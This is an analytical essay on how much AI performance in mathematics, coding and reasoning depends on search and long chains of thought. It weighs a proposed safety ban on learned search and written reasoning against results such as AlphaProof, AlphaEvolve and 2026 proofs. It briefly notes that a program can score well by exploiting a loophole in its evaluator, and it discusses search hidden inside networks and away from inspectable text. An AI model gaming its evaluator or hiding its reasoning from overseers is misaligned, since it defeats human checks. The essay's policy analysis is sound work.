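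Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty nearly matched simple sampling while using a quarter of the computation, for example 16 answers instead of 64. This comparison excludes the computation needed to estimate a problem's difficulty, for which Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers per problem.

### Why more attempts need a checker

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

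1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a problem with p = 5%, this gives 40% for 10 attempts, 92% for 50 and 99.4% for 100. These are success rates only if something can recognize a correct answer, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. An answer picked at random is right 5% of the time, however many attempts there are.

A majority vote is a partial substitute that works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. For example, a large enough vote finds the right answer if 40% of attempts are right and the errors are scattered. But if 30% are right and 50% make the same mistake, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

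An unreliable judge also limits how much extra attempts can help. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts at the problem above, it accepts all 50 correct answers and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right only 51% of the time, however many attempts are made.

Generating more answers helped o1 more when the answers could be tested. On GPQA, the science test, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%. A version trained further for programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when OpenAI chose the submissions using test cases and a learned scorer, and would have averaged 156 with random choices. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any selection, because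 the contest's grader checked the submissions.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but gains nothing from more attempts. The mix of problems also affects the shape of the curve, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes, citing work by Schaeffer and colleagues. For example, if three problems have success rates of 50%, 5% and 0.5%, the average share solved is 18.5% with one attempt, 48% with 10 and 80% with 100. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 30 points, so the average looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, although no single problem follows such a line. The smooth curves therefore partly reflect how test designers mix easy and hard questions.

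Parallel attempts have a clear advantage in speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer chains gained more accuracy per token than majority votes did, but that a vote could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because its attempts can run side by side.

### Returns on current models

The broadest recent measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger compute budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from its usual level to the largest tested. The last column converts this gain to a common scale.

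| Test | Tokens per attempt | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
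| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the budget grew by only about a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores had levelled off long before the limit. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

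These budgets include everything a model reads and writes, including the results of its tools, so the curves show the effect of longer work, not only longer reasoning. The curves also count a model as successful if any of its submissions is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this feedback made no statistically significant difference. One likely reason is that models could check part of their work on those tests by running code.

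The strongest models of late 2026 also think at great length. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports results on the firm's index of nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with a score of 65 at maximum effort. It wrote 275 million tokens across the index, while the median for comparable models was 73 million. An average task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54.

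A model's highest effort setting doesn't always produce its best score. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code. On this test, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its "xhigh" setting, for $14.19 per task, and 45.7% at "max", for $44.70 (Aleinikov, *Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists one standard price, $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the "max" runs probably cost more because they used more tokens. A cap that ruled out only the "max" setting would not have lowered the model's best score on this test.

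### Thinking longer or training a larger model

A developer who can't use reasoning might train a larger model instead. Snell and colleagues worked out how to compare the two fairly. Let X be the computation for training a model and Y the computation for all its later use. A model with M times as many weights, trained on the same text, needs M(X + Y). With that same total, the smaller model can multiply its computation in use by

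M + (M − 1)X/Y.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and use takes about two, so the ratio of training compute to compute in use (X/Y) is three times the number of training tokens divided by the number of tokens processed in use. The larger model had about 14 times as many weights. With 0.16 tokens in use per training token, the smaller model can use 258 times as much compute on each question. With 22 tokens in use per training token, it can use only 16 times as much, because running the small model at length then takes about as much compute as running the large one.

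The smaller model with extra computation usually did better on easy and medium problems or when use was light, while the larger model usually did better on the hardest problems or under heavy use. The larger model was 14 times the size of the smaller one because that was the model available for comparison, and it presumably wrote out its solutions too. The experiment therefore compares increasing model size with adding attempts and revisions, not with written reasoning as a whole.

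The rate at which direct answers improve gives a rough estimate of the second restriction's effect. On Greenblatt's 907 problems, direct accuracy rose from 37.0% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 45.2% for Opus 4.5, released that November. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 reached 90.6%. If direct accuracy kept rising by 8.2 points every six months, it would reach 90.6% in 2.8 years. If the log odds of success grew steadily instead, which allows for slower progress near 100%, it would take 3.6 years.

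Suppose again that the compute available to developers, adjusted for better algorithms, triples every year. Matching Opus 4.5's reasoning with direct answers would then take about 20 to 50 times as much training compute. A developer who scaled weights and training text equally would need roughly five to seven times as many weights. Jones's factor of 34 for replacing search in Hex also falls between 20 and 50, though that may be a coincidence.

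This estimate extrapolates from two models of one family, and some of the improvement between them may have come from better training methods rather than size. The problems were also easy for a model that reasons, and the factor should be larger on harder ones. On long serial tasks, such as the sums Kimi K2 couldn't do directly, there may be no such factor, because making a network wider doesn't add consecutive steps.

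### Thinking that adds little or does harm

Returns to thinking time diminish even on problems that suit reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1-32B on 60 AIME problems with different limits on the length of its chain of thought. Accuracy was 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000, 50.2% at 6,000 and 53.8% at 8,000. The gain from each extra 2,000 tokens fell from 8.7 points to 3.6, but the gain per doubling fell only from 8.7 points to 7.3, so most of the decline is what a logarithmic curve would produce. For a second model, s1-32B, the gain per doubling fell from 8.6 points to 5.3, so its curve flattened more than a logarithmic one would.

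The last steps of a chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer weakened. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on arithmetic, logic and bracket matching. They report that errors did the most damage 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps had little or even a negative effect. Gemma 2 9B seemed not to rely on its chain for the logic questions. It answered 99% of them correctly, and errors in its reasoning made it more confident of the right answer.

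That point varies more than the summary suggests, from the fifth of eight steps to the last of sixteen in their detailed results. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a late error may also do little damage because the intact earlier steps already determine the answer. Their chains were also short. In the far longer chains that Qwen3-32B wrote for the 2024 AIME, the last quarter was still worth at least 22 points.

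Extra thinking can also make a correct answer wrong. When Snell and colleagues' model revised its answers, about 38% of the correct ones became wrong, so they needed a vote or a judge to choose among the versions. McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer on HealthBench and then move away from it.

All of these results mean that a cap on reasoning length loses less capability, but they do little to reduce the loss from a full ban, which gives up all the gains from lengthening the chain of reasoning to its most useful length.

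### Whether training makes the chain unnecessary

A model trained to reason at length might learn to get the same results with less reasoning, much as AlphaZero's policy network learns to choose the move that a search would find. Snell and colleagues expected developers to repeatedly train models on the results of their own extended reasoning. If this moves reasoning into the weights, banning written reasoning should reduce performance less over time.

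Newer models often write less. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored two points higher. But each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the price of a task stayed about the same. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that GPT-6 Astra also has more layers than its predecessors. If so, it may use them to carry out some of the consecutive steps that earlier models wrote out as text.

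The saving can also come without a higher price. Two months later, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its price per token was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. At that price, the low cost per task means it can't have reached the score just by thinking for much longer.

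A model that learns to use a shorter chain of thought may still need one. Reinforcement learning may only have removed repetition and needless checks, and left the essential steps in the text. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six tests, including software and cybersecurity, newer models needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve. They found no clear reduction on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks, and solving them more reliably, when given large token budgets.

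The performance lost to a ban therefore probably shrinks over time for any fixed set of problems, but may still grow at the frontier. If direct answers in mathematics keep improving at the rate Greenblatt estimated, models may in a few years solve problems without the written reasoning they need today. But if the time horizon with reasoning grows faster than the time horizon without it, restricted models will fall further behind on the hardest work even as they improve. Researchers could test this by comparing several generations of models on the same hard problems with reasoning fully suppressed, since token counts alone are not enough evidence.

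Any shrinkage is also more likely under a ban that doesn't restrict training, because developers would then have a strong incentive to compress reasoning into single passes. That would reduce the capability lost to the second restriction but, as with Leela's networks, could add to the hidden look-ahead that the fourth restriction is meant to remove.

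## How much search stood behind AI results in mathematics, code and algorithms

A ban on search would probably reduce performance most on open research problems, which have no standard method. AI systems have solved hundreds of these problems since 2025, often after hours or days of computation. But nobody has published a rerun of the same problems with search removed, so these successes cannot establish how much search contributed. The useful facts in each case are what generated the candidate solutions, what checked them, how long the run took and what it cost.

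### AlphaProof: tree search over proofs

AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, which is modelled on the board-game system AlphaZero. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and the system wins when the list is empty. A move is a tactic, a command that simplifies a statement, splits it into cases or applies a known theorem.

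Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One tactic splits the goal into a case for even n and a case for odd n. Another rewrites the expression as n(n + 1), a product of two consecutive numbers. AlphaProof handles such choices as follows:

1. Propose. A network reads the open goals, suggests several tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be.
2. Check. Lean runs each tactic, rejects the invalid ones and returns the new list of goals for the others.
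3. Extend. A tree search spends more effort on the promising lines. If two tactics are alternatives, one success is enough, but if a tactic splits a goal into cases, the search has to prove every case.
4. Learn. The network trains on the proofs that the search finds, so its later suggestions improve.

A language model supplied the many problems this loop needs by translating ordinary mathematics into 80 million Lean statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). A mistranslation does little harm, because the result is usually still a statement the system can try to prove or refute.

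For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains during the test. It generates millions of variants of the problem, runs the same loop on them, and updates the network's weights both before and while it works on the original. In the example, variants might include the claim that n² + 3n is even, or that n³ − n is divisible by 6.

Google DeepMind (2024) entered AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, which together reached silver-medal level. People first translated the problems into Lean. Solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

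The first restriction would forbid AlphaProof's tree search. It would also weaken the training on variants, since the search finds the proofs that the network learns from. The network itself suggests tactics and evaluates positions, as in AlphaZero. The Olympiad result doesn't show how many problems the network could have solved by using its first choice of tactic at every step.

### AlphaEvolve: search over programs

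AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for computer programs. A user describes the problem in words and supplies a starting program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) says is typically a naive solution. The user also writes an evaluator, a program that gives every candidate a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process that follows to natural selection:

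1. Sample. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. Change. A language model proposes a modification.
3. Score. The evaluator runs the new program and measures the result.
4. Keep. Correct programs with high scores join the database, and the system drops the rest.

Such a database could fill up with near-copies of one good program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to prevent this. The system can evolve several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, for example the best of each length.

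One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple program might arrange 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a grid and fit a small one into a gap, for a total of 2.54. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. The problem suits this design because the evaluator can score any arrangement immediately, so the search can build on small improvements.

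AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The previous method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, takes 49. Applied recursively to n×n matrices, the new method takes a number of steps that grows as about n^2.79 (the exponent is log 48/log 4), compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's.

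An evaluator can confirm that a new method is fast, but only a proof can show that no possible method is faster than some limit. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that this is the best possible exponent. Search guided by an evaluator is therefore only one of the ways AI systems make discoveries, and ablations of AlphaEvolve don't apply to the others.

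### What the ablations of AlphaEvolve measure

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, and each removal worsened its results on matrix multiplication and on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version always started from the initial program instead of building on earlier successes. Others left out the background information in the prompt, stopped the model from improving its own instructions, limited which parts of the program it could change, or used only a small language model.

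These comparisons are the closest to a controlled test among the famous discoveries, but every version still searches. Even the version without evolution generates many programs and keeps the one with the best score. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to build on earlier candidates, but not how much it helps to have candidates to compare. It did not include a version under the first restriction, where the language model would have to write one program and submit it unscored.

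*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports similar ablations of an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. With 26 circles, a naive baseline needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full system to reach the same result. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve, by 0.06% (a total of 2.93956 against 2.93794). That gain is a new record in mathematics, but it would rarely matter in engineering. The capability lost with a cruder search therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured by solution quality or by the number of records.

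CodeEvolve also ran the same search with two choices of language model. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model, it beat AlphaEvolve on both circle problems but did 0.1% worse at packing circles in a rectangle and 2.5% worse at packing hexagons. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, it matched AlphaEvolve on the rectangle and came within 0.2% on the hexagons. A good search program can make up for a weaker model on some problems but not on others.

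### Olympiad proofs in ordinary prose

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit and didn't use the proof checker Lean. People graded the proofs afterwards, so the models had no reliable checker during the run and had to evaluate their own proofs.

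Google DeepMind said its model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, explores several solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. Neither company has published its full method or the cost, and it is unclear how much of either system's search took place within one chain of thought and how much in a program that managed several chains.

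Huang and Yang (2025) did publish a complete method, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. It works with ordinary commercial models:

1. The model writes a solution and then tries to improve it.
2. With different instructions, the same model checks the proof and lists its errors and gaps.
3. The model corrects the proof in light of that list, and the check starts again.
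4. The program accepts a proof that passes the check several times in a row, and gives up on one that keeps failing.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way, or about 86%. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and submitted the one that looked best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. Both methods use search, so the gap of about 50 points comes from repairing a proof step by step rather than choosing among separate attempts. One would expect this if a correct proof is too long to produce in one try.

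In one year, the time needed for an Olympiad-level result fell from as much as three days to a few hours, and the newer models, which worked in prose, did not use tree search. But they still had to try approaches, find errors and start again, so some of the search had moved from a program that anyone could inspect into the text the models wrote.

### Running times in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations for the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) gives the number of agents. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company on the length of the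 run, and ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026) reports its estimate of the cost.

A month later, the company released hundreds more results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average amount of computation, and Dent (2026) describes the set-up in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Two other cases with a known running time involve Anthropic models. One is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture by the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), described in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The other is an attack that Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its target is HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge.

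| Result | What searched | What checked it | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model | Lean | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version; millions of dollars |
| OpenAI's October results | Mostly one agent given one prompt | Lean, for many of the proofs | On average, the compute of about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model | Lean, then human experts | Complete proof on the third day |
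| Attack on HAWK | Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher | HAWK's designers, who withdrew it the next day | 60 hours; about $100,000 |

The Navier–Stokes effort used about 100 years of agent time if all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. OpenAI had assigned its agents to every open Millennium problem and a few others, so some of that time probably went to problems they didn't solve. The HAWK attack cost about $1,700 an hour, which suggests that many copies of the model worked at once or that they reread a lot of text.

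The October average of three hours, which looks small beside these figures, leaves out failed attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro compute for each success.

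Short runs can still produce new ideas. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The model can't have looked up such a construction. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the company's earlier disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points at unit distance turned up in May during the evaluation of an unreleased model, not in a special campaign.

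OpenAI launched the Navier–Stokes run after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, using both companies' models. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company, and asked whether its model had trained on their drafts. Willison reports that OpenAI said the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer a further question about training. A hint that a problem is solvable, or that one approach is promising, can greatly reduce the search needed, so 88 hours may understate how long the proof would have taken without one.

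### Proofs with less visible search

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that when a bounded polynomial in many yes-or-no variables takes widely different values, at least one variable must have a substantial effect. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs. After the first proof, PSI ran its system on related problems, and the system improved the result twice.

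Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, doesn't know how much of the proof came from PSI's research program and how much from the model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he is also surprised that OpenAI's October release did not include a proof, and assumes that the company had tried to find one. If so, a three-day run succeeded where a shorter one had failed, but the models also differed, so this isn't good evidence that longer search helped.

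The Riemann hypothesis, first stated in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose where to look, first in an easier version of the setting and then in another where two ideas might be combined. In the same article, Alpöge says that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. A person therefore did part of the search, and restrictions on neural networks would not apply to that part.

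The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Lean only guarantees that the steps follow from one another. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that people therefore also have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

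The length of this proof is weak evidence of how much search produced it. A finished proof omits the failed attempts, and it can be long because it contains routine material. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. It is unclear how much computation Claude used.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the year's most important result in computational complexity for now. It concerns two similar formulas. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large matrices, the minus signs make the determinant easy to compute, but the permanent seems to require far more work. The new proofs confirm this for methods that use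 only addition and multiplication. As Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's shows that the number of operations grows at least as fast as

exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c > 0. A polynomial n^k equals exp(k log n), so this bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Both proofs come with Lean code, and Aaronson thinks their techniques look similar. Two similar proofs on one day suggest that neither was a lucky find in an enormous search, unless one company had heard of the other's success. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) says Anthropic credits an internal research model. Aaronson reports no running time or cost for either proof.

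At least one result that week came from a model identified by its public name. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network, in time proportional to the network's size. The algorithm makes no random choices, and researchers had sought one like it for decades. In a statement that Aaronson quotes, the three credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, which they ran at its "Ultra" and "Max" effort settings. They checked and simplified the proof themselves.

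### Search outside the model and inside it

The safety proposal targets search inside a network. AlphaProof's tree search and AlphaEvolve's selection of programs happen outside the network. In both cases, people wrote the standard for judging candidates, which is the rules of Lean for AlphaProof and an evaluator for AlphaEvolve. These standards can still be wrong, since a program can score well by exploiting a loophole in its evaluator, but people can read and correct them.

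Some discoveries depend even less on search inside a network. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A conventional program can do most of such a search and verify the solutions. Even the fourth restriction would allow a network to help write that program, if it could do so without looking ahead.

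OpenAI's October results are closer to what the proposal is meant to prevent. A single agent given a single prompt must decide which approaches to try and which to abandon, which means that much of the search must happen in its chain of thought and tool use. The 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes also made such decisions, in addition to any search by the program that coordinated them. A rule against written reasoning would probably have prevented most of these results. But none of them shows whether the models also look ahead within a single forward pass.

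A ban on such look-ahead could still affect systems that search outside the network, because it might make the network's suggestions worse. How much this matters depends on how often the system checks those suggestions. Suppose a proof takes 20 tactics, and the network suggests the right one with probability 1/4 at each step. If the system can check only complete proofs, it needs about a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. If it had a perfect checker that could recognize each correct tactic immediately, it would need about 4 attempts per step, or 80 in all.

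Suppose the ban halves the probability to 1/8. Testing only complete proofs then takes about a million times as many attempts, while testing every step takes only twice as many. Lean falls between these extremes because it rejects an invalid tactic immediately but doesn't show whether a valid one brings the proof closer to completion. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a hard-coded search could reduce the need for an internal one, at least in fields where a computer can check intermediate steps, which it can't do for an essay or a business plan.

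### Successes without a comparison

The cases show that long computation accompanied many of the most important AI discoveries and that reliable checkers made much of it productive. They don't show how much of the computation was necessary, because the published running times measure how long the successful systems took, not the least time they needed. Models also improved over the same months, and a stronger model may quickly find a result that a weaker one can't find even with much more time.

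The cases also don't show that a restricted system would never have reached the same results. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture given some more years. For such problems, a ban might only delay the results, although people also search when they look for proofs.

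OpenAI could use its October release for an experiment. It has a list of about 4,000 problems, a record of which ones its model solved, and Lean versions of many of the proofs. It could run the same model again on a sample of solved and unsolved problems, suppressing written reasoning in one group, limiting it to a tenth of the usual length in another, and leaving it unrestricted in a third, then grade the attempts with Lean. The model would have to be one trained before October 6 and kept off the internet, so that it couldn't learn or look up the published proofs. The experiment would measure the effect of the second restriction on real research problems, but not the effect of the fourth.

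## The historical argument that search and learning win

Until someone runs such an experiment, estimates of the long-run effect of a ban on search will rest partly on history. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, is the best-known account of that history. Sutton claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more and more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, and he names search as one of the two methods that win. This history suggests that a network forbidden to search would lose to one that can, but does not prove it.

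### Four cases

Sutton's explanation begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a single research project, computing power seems constant, so researchers improve their programs by adding what they know about the subject. This always helps at first, but the gains later level off, and a simpler method that can use far more computation outperforms their programs.

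| Field | Human knowledge that lost | Method that won | Role of search, in Sutton's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | The special structure of the game | Deep search on special hardware, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Decisive; learning contributed little |
| Go | Features of the game that reduced the need to search | Search combined with learning from self-play | Large |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | None mentioned |
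| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep learning | None mentioned |

Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation becomes available. He also concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that let a system discover this complexity for itself.

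### From the essay to a ban on learned search

Sutton doesn't discuss a ban on search inside networks. An argument from the essay to the failure of such a ban needs several steps:

1. Methods that can use growing amounts of computation eventually beat those that can't.
2. Search is one of only two such methods.
3. A ban on learned search takes it away.
4. Systems under the ban will therefore fall far behind.

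The third step doesn't follow from Sutton's cases. Programmers wrote the search in the chess and Go programs, so the first restriction would forbid it but the fourth would not. A developer who accepted only the fourth restriction could still use both of Sutton's methods by training a network on any amount of data and attaching a tree search to it.

The fourth restriction also doesn't limit how much computation a network uses. A forward pass through a given network takes the same number of operations whether its layers look ahead or apply heuristics. Sutton's argument is about methods that can't use extra computation, and nobody has shown that networks without look-ahead have this limitation.

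The fourth step does not account for how far learning can replace search. Sutton lists them as separate methods, but AlphaZero's training stores the results of search in the network's weights, and Jones found that in Hex, training compute and search during play substitute for each other at a steady rate. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) also questions the division, because a system can learn by searching through hypotheses until one fits the data. A ban on learned search would still allow the search through possible weights that happens during training.

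The same paper points out that search tends to be sequential, which makes it a poor fit for parallel hardware. Search may therefore benefit less than learning from cheaper parallel computation.

Sutton's second conclusion supports the argument better. He wants good approximations to be found "by our methods, not by us". A search procedure that arises in training is such a discovery, and a ban on it would be a human decision about how a machine may solve problems. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* applies the lesson just as broadly, predicting that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. But this version of the argument counts equally against every restriction on what a network may learn, so it can't show that a ban on search would reduce capability more than other restrictions would.

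### Whether training favours internal search

A ban reduces capability only if training would otherwise have produced useful search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, argues that training usually would not produce it. The post responds to Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training favours search procedures because they are short to describe.

Short programs can be very slow. The post's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. It is easy to describe, but ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so it needs about that many shuffles on average. A slightly longer program can sort them with at most 45 comparisons.

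A network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass. The post's illustration is at most 50 consecutive steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses to generate and compare candidates can't go toward a better direct answer. Dividing the total equally among ten candidates leaves a tenth for each. The post concludes that training will more often produce a collection of heuristics, and that more computation would improve them.

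It makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Sokoban is close to this exception, and the recurrent network trained on it developed competing routes and chose among them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth also objects that efficient search doesn't have to test candidates one by one. It can use heuristics that work on many kinds of problem, or break a problem into smaller ones and search those.

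The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. In the post, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth means any general method of solving problems. Banning search in Wentworth's sense would forbid much more and probably reduce capability much more, even if training rarely produces search in the post's narrower sense.

### Replies to the essay

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting that the winning methods also depend on human design. Image-recognition networks, for example, use convolution, which builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks estimated that making a network learn this itself would increase training computation by many orders of magnitude.

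People also choose the architecture and label the data. Brooks therefore thought that researchers should compare all the resources each solution uses, including human effort and energy. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarizes the objection as a denial that the famous successes ever came from search and learning alone.

Restricting what a network can compute sometimes saves computation. Convolution does this because it matches the structure of images. A ban on look-ahead doesn't match any such structure in chess or mathematics, so there is little reason to expect a similar saving. Even a useful restriction can later become a handicap, as Leela's developers found when they replaced convolution with a design that connects distant squares directly.

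Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was growing from one year to twenty. A tenfold increase would then take 66 years instead of 3.3. Slower growth weakens Sutton's argument, because general methods take longer to overtake human knowledge, but it also lengthens the lag that a restriction causes.

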